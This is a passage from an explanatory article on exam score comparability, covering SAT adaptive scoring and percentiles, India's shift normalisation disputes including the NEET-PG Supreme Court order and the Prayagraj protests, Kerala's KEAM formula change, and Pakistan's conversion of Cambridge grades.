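- a is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones.
- c is the chance that a student who doesn't know the answer gets it right anyway.

College Board works out a, b and c beforehand by including new questions in real tests without counting them towards anyone's score. At least 1,000 students try each question. After a student's test, a computer finds the value of θ that makes that student's whole pattern of right and wrong answers most likely, and a table converts that value to a score between 200 and 800.

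To see why the pattern matters, suppose two students answer the same two questions, one easy (b = −1) and one hard (b = 1). For both questions, a is 1 and c is 0.2. Each student gets one right. The table gives the chance of each pattern at three levels of ability.

| Ability (θ) | Easy question right, hard one wrong | Easy question wrong, hard one right |
|---|---|---|
| Low (−1) | 42% | 12% |
| Middle (0) | 46% | 9% |
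| High (1) | 36% | 6% |

Of these three levels, the middle one best explains the first student's answers, and the low one best explains the second's. A strong student would rarely miss the easy question, but a weak one could guess the hard question correctly. So the second student gets a lower score, even though both had the same number of correct answers.

This is a reasonable guess about most students, but the second student may have solved the hard problem properly and misread the easy one. A real section has 40 or 50 questions that count, so one odd answer matters much less than in this example. This scoring method is still harder to explain to that student than a rule of one mark per question.

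Scores can be more surprising when the second modules differ. In College Board's *Why Is My SAT Score Lower Than I Expected?*, a student gets 32 of 44 math questions right on one practice test and scores 530, then gets 30 right on another and scores 590.

### Can the easier module hold a student back?

Students worry about the easier module because it seems to rule out a high score. In 2024 an editorial in Wayland Student Press, a high school newspaper, asked how many correct answers a student needed to reach the harder module, how high a student could score after the easier one, and whether that student could outscore someone who took the harder one. The editorial called College Board's failure to explain this "outrageous".

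The technical manual covers much of this, though few students are likely to read it. No fixed number of correct answers gets a student into the harder module, because the app's estimate also depends on which questions the student got right. The possible scores from the two modules overlap, so a student with the easier module can outscore one with the harder module, but the easier module limits how high a score can go. In College Board's simulation, a strong student who deliberately did badly enough to get the easier mathematics module, and then answered everything in it correctly, scored at most 580.

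The ceiling comes mainly from the wrong answers in the first module. The simulation also covered students who did as well as expected in the first module but still took the easier second one. Those with a true score of 680 scored about 700.

College Board's simulated students reached the right module about 93% of the time. Nearly all the errors involved students close to the dividing line, who would have received the same score from either module. This is good evidence that the routing is fair to students who answer as the formula predicts, but weaker evidence that it is fair to a student who panics for the first 35 minutes and then recovers. She would have lost marks on a paper test too, but she could have gone back to the earlier questions after calming down.

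The new design also addresses the better of the two objections from 2018 by giving strong students more of the hard questions needed to tell them apart. College Board now does all its equating before test day and rejects a version if simulations suggest that its scores would be unreliable or distributed differently from those of other versions, so it should reject a test as lopsided as June 2018's. Scores still have some error, typically about 20 points in each section.

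However, equating cannot make two tests measure the same skills. College Board linked the paper and digital scales by having 18,513 students take both tests within a month of each other, and it tells colleges that a 1050 means the same on both. Comparisons over decades are less reliable. Farrington (2026), in *Is The SAT Being Dumbed Down?*, reports a Johns Hopkins study that found the number of vocabulary questions had fallen from 60 to ten and reading passages had shrunk to 97 words. People who earned the same score in different decades may therefore be good at different things.

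### What students can no longer check

Students in 2018 could at least examine their results. After the March, May and October tests, they could buy a copy of the questions with their answers and the correct ones, as Method Learning's *QAS Goes Digital* explains. After other tests, including June's, they could buy a $13.50 report giving each question's type and difficulty and whether they had got it right. They could then count their mistakes and compare their scores with other people's.

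Neither service is available for the digital test, according to College Board's *SAT Score Verification*. Students can pay College Board to verify a score within five months of the test, but College Board would then be checking its own calculation.

College Board's *Why can't I run a Question Analysis Report for a digital SAT?* explains that every student sees a unique set of questions. The page is about reports that schools used to receive on groups of students, and this is a good reason for ending those, since the students no longer answer the same questions. It does not explain why one student could not see the questions she answered herself.

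Security is a stronger reason. College Board draws its tests from a pool of unreleased questions and aims to show any one question to no more than 5% of students. If all students could buy the questions from their own test, coaching companies could soon assemble much of the pool.

A student could not work out her score without a, b and c for each question, even if she had the questions themselves. She gets a rough indication of her performance in four areas of each section. Some of these indications are based on as few as four questions, and College Board warns against reading too much into them. She can take free adaptive practice tests to see how the system behaves, but they don't let her check whether it scored her own test correctly.

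This also means that complaints may reveal less about problems with a digital test. The 2018 petition grew out of comparisons that students could make themselves. If a digital test went wrong in a similar way, they would have much less to compare and might not notice. Test scores are also becoming more important again. Weldon reported in *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions* in August 2026 that Dartmouth, Yale and MIT were leading a return to compulsory test scores.

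### Whom the percentiles include

A scaled score does not depend on who else takes the SAT, but the percentile printed beside it does. The percentile compares a student with the worldwide group described earlier, final-year students from three recent year groups, including those outside the United States. College Board's *SAT School Day Understanding Scores for Students and Families* (2025) says that students with an online account can also see their percentile within their own country and, for Americans, their state.

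College Board publishes another set of percentiles for the United States only, based on a study designed to represent all American students in their last two years of school, including those who would never take the SAT. In 2024 it was still using figures it had produced for the paper test, and it planned to review them in 2026. These examples come from College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, which gives both sets.

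| Total score | Among all American students in the last two years of school | Among recent SAT takers |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 14th | 17th |
| 1000 | 48th | 47th |
| 1200 | 81st | 75th |
| 1400 | 97th | 93rd |

The 75th percentile is more useful to a student who scored 1200 and wants to compare herself with possible rivals for a college place, although many people who take the SAT never apply to a selective college.

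The worldwide group is also changing. Participation outside the United States rose by 13.5% in the class of 2026, while the total number of students fell by 2.5%, according to College Board's *As the SAT Turns 100, Nearly 2 Million Students* (2026). That could shift everyone's percentiles, as with the GMAT. For security reasons, College Board tries out new questions only on students in the United States, so its estimates of difficulty could be slightly wrong for students elsewhere who find particular questions harder or easier than Americans do.

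College Board's guide for families shows how easily percentiles can confuse people. Its sample student, Camila, scores 620 in reading and writing, 500 in mathematics and 1120 in total. The guide puts these scores at the 60th, 70th and 75th percentiles respectively. College Board's table for recent test-takers puts them at the 77th, 50th and 65th. The guide also explains that Camila, an 11th-grader, is being compared with 12th-grade students, yet it then describes the result as her standing among students "in her grade". The sample figures are presumably placeholders, but a parent who used them to learn how to read a report would think Camila was better at mathematics than at reading.

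## India: comparing candidates who sat different papers

India's biggest examinations rank hundreds of thousands of people for university places or government jobs. Many run in several sittings, called shifts, because there are too few secure test centres for everyone to sit at once. Each shift has different questions, since candidates in the first could otherwise pass them on. The authority then adjusts the scores so that it can rank candidates who answered different papers. In India this adjustment is called normalisation.

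The number of sittings can be large. In December 2017, Uttar Pradesh's police recruitment board used 29 different papers for an examination with 630,926 applicants, as Justice Lalit (2022) records in *State of Uttar Pradesh & Ors. versus Atul Kumar Dwivedi & Ors*. The Joint Entrance Examination (JEE) for engineering colleges has about a million candidates and ten sittings, according to a lawyer quoted in LiveLaw's running report of a Supreme Court hearing, *NEET-PG 2025* (2025).

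### A percentile within each sitting

The National Testing Agency (NTA), the central government body that runs JEE's first stage, converts every raw mark to a percentile within the candidate's own sitting. A recruitment commission in the state of Odisha has adopted the same method and reprints the agency's instructions in OSSSC's *Procedure for Compilation of Examination Scores for Multi Session/Slot Papers*. The formula is:

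P = 100 × m / n

- m is the number of people in the sitting who scored the same as the candidate or lower.
- n is the number of people who took the examination in that sitting.
- P is the candidate's percentile, which replaces the raw mark.

The agency calculates P to seven decimal places to reduce ties, then merges the percentiles from all the sittings into one ranking. If two people still tie, it compares their percentiles in mathematics, then physics, then chemistry. If those are all equal, it ranks the older person higher.

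Suppose 200,000 people apply for 18,000 college places, and a computer randomly assigns half to a morning sitting and half to an afternoon one. The morning paper is harder. Kavya takes it and scores 120 out of 200, while Imran scores 128 in the afternoon.

| Candidate | Paper | Raw mark | Scored that mark or lower | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavya | Morning (harder) | 120 | 92,000 of 100,000 | 92nd |
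| Imran | Afternoon (easier) | 128 | 90,000 of 100,000 | 90th |

The places go to the top 9%. In Kavya's group 8% beat her, and in Imran's group 10% beat him, so she gets a place and he does not, although he scored eight more marks. This is reasonable if the two groups are equally able.

Kavya's percentile compares her only with the people in her sitting, whereas an SAT score is adjusted for the estimated difficulty of the questions.

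The formula keeps the order of candidates within each sitting but not the gaps between their marks. In the agency's illustration, 142,482 people take an examination in four sittings, and the highest marks are 335, 346, 331 and 332. All four top scorers get a percentile of 100. After the tie-breaks, the person with 331 marks comes first in the combined ranking and the person with 346 comes fourth. The 346 might reflect an easier paper or an exceptional candidate, but the formula would give it a percentile of 100 in either case.

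### When one sitting has stronger candidates

Now suppose the two papers are equally hard and Kavya and Imran both score 120, but Kavya's morning group happens to be stronger. In her sitting 11% of candidates score more than 120, compared with 5% in Imran's. Kavya is therefore at the 89th percentile and Imran at the 95th, so he gets a college place. She misses out, despite doing as well as he did, because she sat the exam with stronger candidates.

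Nobody could detect this mistake from the marks alone. A sitting with few high marks may have had a hard paper or weak candidates, and the percentile formula always treats the paper as the cause. Questions shared between sittings, as in equating, would help to tell the two apart, but the formula does not use them.

The agency uses random allocation as a safeguard. It argues that this prevents bias, and that bias is unlikely with so many candidates from all over the country. For most candidates this is a good argument. If a computer splits 200,000 people at random into two equal sittings, each will usually get between about 9,870 and 10,130 of the 20,000 strongest candidates. Someone on the edge of that group would gain or lose roughly 0.13 of a percentile point.

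Chance matters more when there are very few places. If an authority wants only the top 200 people, the formula selects 100 from each of the two sittings. But there is about a 6% chance that one sitting contains at least 114 of the 200 strongest candidates, and then at least 14 of them miss out because of the sitting they were randomly assigned to.

Random allocation also covers everyone who registers, but the formula counts only those who turn up. In the agency's illustration, 12% of candidates miss the first sitting and 18% miss the fourth. If badly prepared candidates are more likely to stay at home, those who take the fourth sitting will be a somewhat stronger group, and their percentiles will be a little too low.

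### "One day, one exam"

The Uttar Pradesh Public Service Commission recruits for state government jobs. On 5 November 2024 it announced that it would hold any examination with more than 500,000 candidates in more than one sitting, and compare candidates using a formula based on relative performance in each sitting. Firstpost's *Prayagraj student protests* (2024) gives the plans for two preliminary examinations that December. The Provincial Civil Service examination, with over 600,000 candidates, was to have two sittings, on 7 and 8 December. The examination for review officers and their assistants, with over a million candidates, was to have three, on 22 and 23 December.

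On 11 November, job applicants began a protest outside the commission's headquarters in Prayagraj. Around 10,000 people from across the state took part, according to Scroll's *Uttar Pradesh*. Some carried placards that read "One day, one exam". They wanted everyone to take each exam in a single sitting and answer the same questions.

Saurav Shah, a protester, complained in The Hindu's *UPPSC aspirants protest continues for third day over exam format* (2024) that normalisation would raise marks in some sittings and lower them in others. He said people with lower marks might be selected while those who had performed better failed. He was right that a lower mark can beat a higher one, as Kavya's 120 beat Imran's 128. But a higher mark on an easier paper is not necessarily a better performance, so this alone does not make the result unfair.

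Other protesters did not trust the commission to run the new system. The state government had cancelled the review officers' examination in March over allegations that the February paper had leaked, and the replacement had then been postponed several times. Ashwini Vishwakarma, an applicant from Prayagraj, asked how, after that, candidates could trust the commission's decision to change the format, and argued that a paper was much less likely to leak with only one sitting.

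The commission replied that normalisation was essential because papers vary in difficulty, and that respected recruitment bodies across the country used it. According to *As UPPSC aspirants protest for 2nd day, U.P. govt. faces flak* (Kumar, 2024), it also said that many candidates supported its decision and that Telegram channels and YouTubers were spreading confusion. It did not say how many, and a crowd of 10,000 cannot show what most of the 1.6 million applicants thought.

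After the leak, the commission stopped using private schools and restricted the examinations to government and government-aided schools in 41 districts. This let it choose its centres more carefully but left it with fewer seats, which gave it a practical reason to use several sittings.

The commission and Vishwakarma disagreed about which system was safer, and each had a point. With three papers, there are more that could be stolen, but fewer centres are easier to guard. Normalisation doesn't prevent leaks, and it can concentrate the harm from a leak on honest candidates in the affected sitting. If 1,000 people in a sitting of 100,000 buy the paper and get the highest marks, an honest candidate ranked just below them loses one percentile point, while an equally good candidate in another sitting loses nothing.

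Akhilesh Yadav, who leads the opposition Samajwadi Party, said the governing party wanted to hold elections across India at once but could not hold an exam at one time in one state. The comparison is imperfect because an exam paper, unlike a ballot paper, has to be kept secret beforehand.

On 14 November protesters broke through police barricades, and students accused officers of beating them. The same day, the commission agreed to hold the civil service examination on a single day and set up a committee to consider the review officers' examination. Many protesters stayed because this met only one of their two demands. The last of them had left by the evening of 15 November, after the commission confirmed the new date for the civil service examination and postponed the review officers' examination.

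The commission's notice scheduled the civil service examination in "two shifts" on 22 December. Every candidate took both papers, general studies in one shift and aptitude in the other, as CollegeDekho's *UPPSC PCS Prelims 2024 in two shifts* explains. Everyone therefore answered the same questions and scores did not need normalising, so the commission had conceded more than the phrase "two shifts" might suggest.

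### The Supreme Court's order of 30 May 2025

Doctors in India who want to train as specialists take a national entrance examination called NEET-PG. In 2024, the National Board of Examinations in Medical Sciences held it in two sittings and normalised the scores. It planned to do the same on 15 June 2025, and petitioners asked the Supreme Court to stop this.

The petitioners argued that two papers can never be equally difficult, so holding two sittings would be arbitrary and would deny candidates a level playing field. They also said the board had had plenty of time since the previous year to arrange a single sitting. The Supreme Court of India's order deciding the matter, *Aditi & Ors. versus National Board of Examination in Medical Sciences* (2025), also mentions a complaint about the disclosure of answer sheets and question papers, which the judges left until after the examination.

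The board gave two main reasons for keeping two sittings. It said it could not easily find enough secure centres for so many people at once, and that a single sitting might attract "unscrupulous elements" and lead to malpractice. It also warned that searching for more centres would delay the examination and the admissions that depended on it.

The three judges did not accept that India lacked the centres to examine all 242,678 applicants, who were spread over the whole country, at the same time. They also noted that the board charged each applicant ₹3,500, or ₹2,500 for those from certain disadvantaged groups and those with disabilities. Even if every applicant had paid the lower fee, the board would have collected about ₹607 million.

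The court held that two sittings "would invariably enable arbitrariness" because the papers were bound to differ somewhat. It said examiners could use normalisation in exceptional circumstances but not every year, particularly when the number of applicants was not "unduly large". The court ordered the board to hold the examination in one sitting and allowed it to ask for more time if it could not find enough centres. The board asked, and the court let it move the examination to 3 August but ruled out any further extension, as The Week's *SC allows NEET PG 2025 to be held on August 3* (2025) reported.

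### Are two sittings arbitrary?

The court was right that no two papers are exactly equal in difficulty, but this alone does not make holding an exam in two sittings arbitrary, because normalisation might remove most of the difference. The argument also requires evidence that the remaining error is large enough to matter, and the order does not estimate that error.

At the hearing, the board's lawyer, Maninder Acharya, argued that normalisation existed to deal with slight differences in difficulty. "Why have normalisation at all?" Justice Vikram Nath asked, since candidates would still get papers of different difficulty. A lawyer for the petitioners said that two sittings would "reward luck", according to LiveLaw.

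Luck also affects scores when every candidate sits the same paper. A doctor who spent the last week revising kidney disease will do better if the paper has five questions on kidneys than if it has one. Normalisation adds another source of luck. With about 121,000 people assigned at random to each sitting, its effect would probably be small for most candidates, but a small error can still decide whether someone on the borderline gets a place.

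The board could have made this case much better with figures from 2024 showing how similarly the two groups had performed in their earlier medical examinations, or how many candidates would have gained or lost a place under another reasonable method of adjustment.

Acharya instead pointed out that JEE was just as competitive and had ten sittings. That shows normalisation is common in India, but a common practice can still be unfair. JEE also has about four times as many candidates, so its organisers have a better excuse for holding several sittings. Still, the court's reasoning that differences in difficulty make two sittings arbitrary for doctors would also apply to JEE's ten sittings for engineers.

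The ruling makes more sense as a rule about avoidable error. Normalisation adds some uncertainty that a single paper avoids, so an authority that can reasonably seat everyone together should do so, though one with a million candidates may not be able to. On this reading, exceptional circumstances justify accepting the extra error but don't remove it, and the board lost because it had not shown that it needed two sittings.

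The judges were less convincing about how long the change would take. They thought two weeks was enough to find the extra centres, but the examination took place in August, nine weeks after the order.

### Why people distrusted a simple formula

The percentile formula is one division and one multiplication, so anyone who can work out a percentage can follow it. It is far simpler than the calculation England used for A levels in 2020. To check a result, however, a candidate would need to know how many people in the sitting scored the same or lower. Under Odisha's procedure, the commission publishes only the percentiles, so candidates are not even told their raw marks.

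They also have to trust the allocation of candidates to sittings, which happens before anyone applies the formula. Justice Sanjay Kumar asked Acharya whether it involved human intervention, and she replied that it was "completely random and entirely computerised". That may well be true, but a doctor who did badly cannot check it. An authority could offer better evidence by publishing the number of absentees in each sitting and the average earlier results of those who attended.

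There are several versions of normalisation. RRB Chennai's *Notice for Normalization Methodology for All CENs* (2024), from one of the boards that recruit railway staff, describes a version that starts with percentiles but converts them back to marks. The board chooses a base sitting, normally the one with the highest average, and gives each candidate the mark that someone at the same percentile got in that sitting. Imran's sitting would be the base in the first example, so he would keep his 128 and Kavya's 120 would rise to perhaps 132. The ranking would be the same as with plain percentiles, but marks would rise for most people outside the base sitting, which might be easier to accept.

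Hindustan Petroleum, a state-owned oil company, uses a different calculation. Its *Normalization Formula* (2022) adjusts marks for the average and spread in each sitting. Suppose the base sitting has an average of 60 and a spread of 12, and another has an average of 50 and a spread of 10. A mark of 65 in the second sitting is 15 above average. The formula multiplies the 15 by 12/10 and adds the result to 60, which gives 78. This can rank candidates differently from the percentile method when the marks in one sitting bunch together in an unusual way. The choice between two published formulas could therefore decide whether a candidate gets a job, even though neither is obviously wrong.

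Normalisation can also cause disputes over a fixed pass mark. The police board in Uttar Pradesh had told applicants that they needed at least 50% to be eligible. After the 29 sittings, it let through 5,461 people who had more than half the raw marks, and also 5,713 who had more than half after normalisation. In 2018, some of the first group asked a court to exclude people who had passed only because of normalisation. They argued that the recruitment rules required 50% and that the board had no power to use a normalised score instead.

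On relational fairness, the board had the better argument, because 48% on a hard paper can be a stronger performance than 52% on an easy one. It had also announced the normalisation about six months before the examination. But people naturally read "50% marks" as a promise about the marks they earn on the paper, and the original advertisement said each sitting would have a different paper but did not explain how this would affect the pass mark.

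### What a single sitting costs

The board that runs NEET-PG had booked 448 centres in 195 cities for two sittings. For one sitting it needed more than 1,000 centres in over 250 cities, according to Free Press Journal's *NEET-PG 2025*. Other reports said the number of centres had to rise from 450 to 900. The board's technology partner, Tata Consultancy Services, also had to supply computer hardware to more places, according to Medical Dialogues' *NEET PG 2025 to be held on August 3 in Single Shift*, and Careers360 reported that the board would need more invigilators and security staff.

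The change delayed the examination by seven weeks, which also delayed the start of admissions. Brijesh Sutaria, a medical education activist in Mumbai, thought some of this delay was unnecessary and asked why the board could not hold the examination on a weekday.

The board planned to let candidates choose their test cities again. Using more cities should shorten some journeys, but when everyone sits the exam at once, seats in popular cities run out sooner and candidates who miss them have to travel. The public broadcaster's *UPPSC reschedules PCS Pre Exam to December 22* (News On Air, 2024) gives a different view of travel in Uttar Pradesh, where the commission's change let candidates finish the civil service examination in one day.

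More centres also mean more sites to secure and more computers that can fail. When doctors took NEET-PG on 30 August 2026, some in Jaipur said their computers had shut down six or seven times, and students there protested, according to Business Standard's *Technical glitches mar Neet-PG exam at Jaipur centres, students protest* (2026). Candidates who answer the same questions can therefore still face very unequal conditions. If an authority lets the affected candidates retake the exam, it will need a second paper and will again have to compare scores from different papers, though for fewer people.

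Percentiles work poorly for small groups. In 2026 the NTA arranged new dates for 565 people who had missed their postgraduate university entrance tests because of disruption in the state of Meghalaya and at centres abroad. It used their raw marks without normalising them, according to Free Press Journal's *CUET PG 2026*. If 20 people had taken a rescheduled paper, the top scorer would have received a percentile of 100, however weak the group was. Raw marks avoid this problem, but they are fair only if the replacement papers were about as hard as the originals.

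### After the leak of 2026

Nearly 2.5 million people take NEET-UG, the undergraduate medical entrance examination, each year, and they all sit the same pen-and-paper test. The NTA held it on 3 May 2026, cancelled it on 12 May after allegations of a leak, and held a retest on 21 June (ThePrint, *SC asks petitioners seeking NTA reforms to file their replies*, 2026). If candidates had sat separate papers on several days, the agency might have been able to cancel only the sitting with the leaked paper.

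The education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resigned in July over the controversy. By then officials were planning a computer-based exam for 2027, to be held over at least six days at more than 1,000 centres, according to The Pioneer's *NEET UG 2027 to be held as computer-based test over 6 days* (2026). The NTA generally runs two sittings a day, so six days could have meant 12 papers, each taken by about 200,000 candidates.

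Such a plan would make normalisation routine, and the Supreme Court said in 2025 that it should not be. The government could answer that NEET-UG has ten times as many candidates as NEET-PG, and that the court objected most strongly to normalisation where the number of candidates was manageable. In its order, the court did not say what number would be "unduly large".

In August the government told the court that it was still considering the change to computer-based testing and would wait for advice from a task force led by Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the technology company Infosys. By November officials expected the examination to stay on pen and paper until at least 2028, according to Jagran Josh's *NEET UG CBT Mode Only by 2028* (2026). The government had extended the task force's term to 27 January 2027. Officials in Karnataka had warned that it would be hard to write several papers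 of comparable difficulty, while Tamil Nadu and Kerala were worried about rural candidates taking a test on computers.

For engineering applicants, JEE still used percentiles to compare candidates across sittings in 2026, Careers360 reported. In mid-November, the states were discussing whether to hold several sessions of the medical entrance exam and also count students' final school marks, so that less would depend on one examination (Jagran Josh, *NEET UG Exam Reforms*, 2026). But those marks come from different school boards, and states had already told the task force that the boards' standards differed.

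## Kerala and Pakistan: converting marks between examination boards

In India and Pakistan, pupils at neighbouring schools may follow different syllabuses, sit different boards' final examinations, and then apply for the same university places. Someone has to decide how to convert marks between boards. This is harder than comparing two sittings of one examination. A computer can assign candidates to sittings at random, but families choose their children's schools, so one board's pupils may be better than another's.

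### Two formulas for a school mark

The south Indian state of Kerala ranks applicants to its engineering colleges through KEAM, an examination for professional courses. Half of the 600 marks come from an entrance test that all applicants take, and half from their final school marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. According to Careers360, about 70% of the 67,505 people in the 2025 ranking had studied under the state board and 27% under the Central Board of Secondary Education (CBSE), a national board.

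The Commissioner for Entrance Examinations (CEE) set out the established formula for school marks in CEE's *Prospectus 2025* (2025). Like Hindustan Petroleum's formula, it adjusts marks for average and spread:

Y = M + S × (X − m) / s

- X is the student's mark out of 100 in a subject.
- m is the average mark of everyone who passed that subject with the student's board that year, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of spread.
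- M and S are the average and standard deviation for four boards combined, from 2009 to 2025.
- Y is the mark that counts towards the ranking.

On 1 July 2025 the state government replaced this with a simpler formula:

Y = 100 × X / H

H is the highest mark any of the board's students got in the subject that year. If the best CBSE physics student got 95, a CBSE mark of 70 became 73.68, as the news site Onmanorama explained in *KEAM 2025 results out; check out new normalisation formula here* (2025). The government also stopped weighting the three subjects equally. Mathematics now counted for 150 of the 300 school marks, physics for 90 and chemistry for 60.

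In an invented example, Meera studied under the state board and Arjun under CBSE. The state board's average is 82 in every subject, with a standard deviation of 15. CBSE's average is 70, with a standard deviation of 20. For the two boards combined, the average is 76 and the standard deviation is 18. The highest mark is 100 in every subject at both boards except CBSE physics, where it is 95.

| | Meera (state board) | Arjun (CBSE) |
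|---|---|---|
| Marks in mathematics, physics and chemistry | 97, 94, 91 | 90, 86, 94 |
| Total before conversion | 282 | 270 |
| Total under the old formula | 271.2 | 282.0 |
| Total under the new formula and weights | 284.7 | 272.9 |

In mathematics, both students are one standard deviation above their board's average, so the old formula gives each of them 94. The new formula leaves their mathematics marks at 97 and 90, because the top mark at each board was 100. If they do equally well in the entrance test, Arjun is 10.8 marks ahead under the old rules and Meera is 11.8 ahead under the new ones. About four marks of that change come from the new subject weights, which help Meera because mathematics is her best subject.

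The old formula is fair if every board's average student is equally good. That is doubtful here, because CBSE's average covers pupils all over India and the state board's covers only Kerala. If Kerala's pupils are stronger than the Indian average, the formula takes too many marks from Meera.

The new formula assumes instead that the best student at every board is equally good. At a large board, somebody usually gets full marks or close to it, so the formula corrects very little, however generous the examiners are. At a small board, it may correct too much. If the highest mark is 88, a mark of 80 becomes 90.9, whether the paper was hard or the board had no outstanding students that year.

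### A new rule an hour before the results

State-board students had complained that they lost marks under the old formula. The newspaper Kerala Kaumudi (2025) reported losses of 20 to 40 marks, even for students who had done well at school. R. Bindu, the higher education minister, said a state-board student could have lost 35 marks, and that the government had adopted a formula "fair to all" (Onmanorama, 2025).

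A review committee reported on 2 June that any new formula needed a thorough study, for which there was no time that year, according to a later judgment of the Kerala High Court (2026). It suggested giving the entrance test 60% of the weight instead of 50%. The government kept the test's weight at 50% and changed the formula anyway, although three ministers had raised serious concerns in cabinet about doing so that year, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *KEAM*.

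By then applications had been closed for almost four months, and candidates had taken the entrance test in April and known their scores since 14 May. The government issued its order at 4.48 pm on 1 July and published the ranking an hour later.

CBSE students challenged the change in court. The State's lawyer argued that a clause in the prospectus allowed changes at any time, even on the day of the ranking. On 9 July Justice D. K. Singh of the Kerala High Court (2025) held that the power to change the rules ended once candidates had taken the examination, and ordered a new ranking under the old formula. Two judges dismissed the State's appeal the next day, and the revised list came out that night.

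The number of CBSE students in the top 100 rose from 55 to 79, while the number of state-board students fell from 43 to 21, according to The News Minute's *KEAM 2025 revised rank list released after court order*. One state-board student fell from 8th to 185th (Onmanorama, 2025).

Some state-board students then asked the Supreme Court to stop the revised ranking. They argued that the government had the power to amend the prospectus and that the High Court had interfered in a matter of policy, Kerala Kaumudi reported. On 16 July the Supreme Court declined to disturb that year's admissions but agreed to consider the legal question about changing such a formula (Bawa, *Supreme Court Refuses To Interfere With KEAM Admission Process*, 2025). The students stopped contesting the 2025 ranking and hoped that the next year's applicants would benefit (Onmanorama, *Kerala board students step back ending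 KEAM 2025 legal fight*, 2025).

### The timing and the formula

The CBSE students' complaint about timing is very strong. The government had published a rule, taken applications under it and held the examination, so applicants could legitimately expect it to keep the rule. The subject weights could also have affected how they prepared. A student who knew that mathematics would count for half the school marks might have spent less time on chemistry.

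Justice Singh went further, writing that somebody appeared to have seen that state-board students had done badly and changed the rule to please them. The timing makes this suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. Bindu said the aim was to correct a disadvantage that state-board students had suffered the year before (Careers360's *KEAM 2025*, 2025), and the government may have been acting on that complaint, though far too late.

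Lawyers on the state-board students' side also defended the timing of the change, citing an earlier ruling that curing an injustice does not count as changing the eligibility rules. That ruling would justify a late correction if the old formula were plainly unjust. But the formula had been in use for more than a decade, the committee had asked for more study, and a lawyer for the CBSE students said that nobody had produced evidence of injustice (Onmanorama, 2025).

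Justice Singh did not decide which formula was fairer. His main reason for rejecting the new one would not have applied if the government had announced it in February.

### The same formula in 2026

In December 2025 the government set up a committee of three officials, who recommended the highest-mark formula, which neighbouring Tamil Nadu had used since 2007, and the new subject weights. This time the government put the change into the 2026 prospectus, which it approved on 1 January, before anyone applied.

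CBSE students sued again and lost, first before a single judge on 8 June and then on appeal on 19 June. They argued that CBSE's questions were less direct and its marking stricter, which made full marks harder to get. According to the minutes reproduced in the Kerala High Court's *Jomon Jaison & Others Versus The State Of Kerala* (2026), the officials had already said that all the boards based their syllabuses on the same national textbooks and that students' preparation did not differ much.

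The officials' argument supports the formula they abolished. If students at different boards are about equally well prepared, a gap between the boards' averages probably comes from the papers and the marking. The old formula removed that gap, and the new one mostly leaves it in place.

Justice Bechu Kurian Thomas, who heard the case first, was impressed that the new formula could never lower anyone's marks, and the students' lawyers agreed that it could not. But a ranking depends on the differences between candidates, so a student whose marks stay the same can still fall behind when other students' marks rise. According to *Normalization of Marks* (2019), an earlier formula, in Kerala's 2011 prospectus, left state-board marks unchanged and converted all others to the state board's scale. Under that rule, Meera would have kept her 282 marks but ranked behind Arjun, whose 270 would have become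 291.

The judges also said that courts should rarely overrule a government on academic policy, and they found no proof of bad faith, which is enough to make the formula lawful. The students' strongest remaining point was that the three officials included no independent statistician and had set aside the earlier review's caution. The court thought the officials' experience of education and entrance examinations was sufficient, but comparing two examinations requires different knowledge from running one.

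The new formula is at least easier to follow. Meera needs only her own marks and the highest marks at her board, whereas the old calculation used 17 years of results from four boards. Even so, the careers writer B. S. Warrier got it wrong. He told Onmanorama that a CBSE mark of 70 would be multiplied by 95/90 and that this favoured state-board students, but that calculation would have raised the CBSE student's mark to about 74.

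### What is an A* worth in Pakistan?

Pakistan's local boards award marks, while Cambridge, the British examination board, awards letter grades. About 100,000 students in Pakistan received Cambridge results in August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *100k Pak students receive Cambridge results* (2026). Those applying to Pakistani universities need their grades converted to local marks.

Pakistan's Inter Boards Coordination Commission (IBCC) publishes its conversion of grades to marks in *Grade Conversion of GCSE/IGCSE/GCE'O' Levels*. An A is worth 85 marks out of 100, a B 75, a C 65, a D 55 and an E 45. Since 2021, an A* has been worth more than 90, with a separate figure for each subject and examination session.

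The figure for an A* depends on how well the best local students do. KIMS, a Pakistani school, describes it as the average mark of top students in the local pre-university course. When the commission extended the rule to the International Baccalaureate in 2022, it set the top grade equal to the mean of the highest subject marks at Pakistani boards, according to the International Baccalaureate's *IBCC improves the conversion formula of IB programmes*. For 2026, an A* at A level is worth 95 in physics, 94 in chemistry, biology and mathematics, and 93 in computer science, according to Maqsad, which runs an online conversion calculator. At O level, which students take about two years earlier, it is worth 93 in English and Urdu and 94 in other subjects.

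Suppose Hina has an A* in all eight of her O levels and in A-level physics, chemistry and biology. On the 2026 figures, she gets 1,033 marks out of 1,100, or 93.9%. Omar has an A in every subject and gets 935, or 85%. A local student with 1,050 marks ranks above them both, even though Hina has the highest possible grade in every subject.

When local boards award near-perfect marks, students like Hina have good reason to object. An A* is converted to the average of the boards' highest marks, which is lower than the highest mark at the most generous board. If the best physics students at three boards get 99, 95 and 91, an A* is worth 95, and no Cambridge student can match the 99. Even if Hina answered every question correctly, she would get 95, because her certificate shows only the grade.

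Omar may have a better complaint. If he missed an A* in physics by one mark, he loses ten marks in the conversion, whereas a local student who gets one more answer wrong may lose only one. The value of an A* also rises when local boards mark more generously, but an A stays at 85, so he falls further behind both the local students and Hina.

### The local students' case

A student at a local board can answer that 1,050 marks is a rare achievement there, and that she earned them on her board's papers. If 20% of Cambridge chemistry students in Pakistan got an A* and only 1% of local students got 94 or more (these figures are invented), the conversion would already put that 20% level with the top 1% of local students. Making an A* worth 100 would put them above almost everybody at the local boards.

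She could also point out that letter grades hide weaknesses as well as strengths. A Cambridge student who only just reaches an A gets the same 85 marks as one who almost reaches an A*. If Cambridge lowered the boundary for an A to 75% because a paper was hard, a student who only just reached it would gain ten marks in the conversion.

The Cambridge students would reply that their group is stronger, so a fifth of them may deserve to be level with the local elite. They could add that their examinations test understanding while local ones reward memorising. The commission partly conceded this at a meeting in September 2026, when it agreed to move assessment away from rote learning and towards understanding, as Naqvi (2026) reported in *New policy sets 40% minimum passing marks*. But that decision does not establish how many marks the difference is worth.

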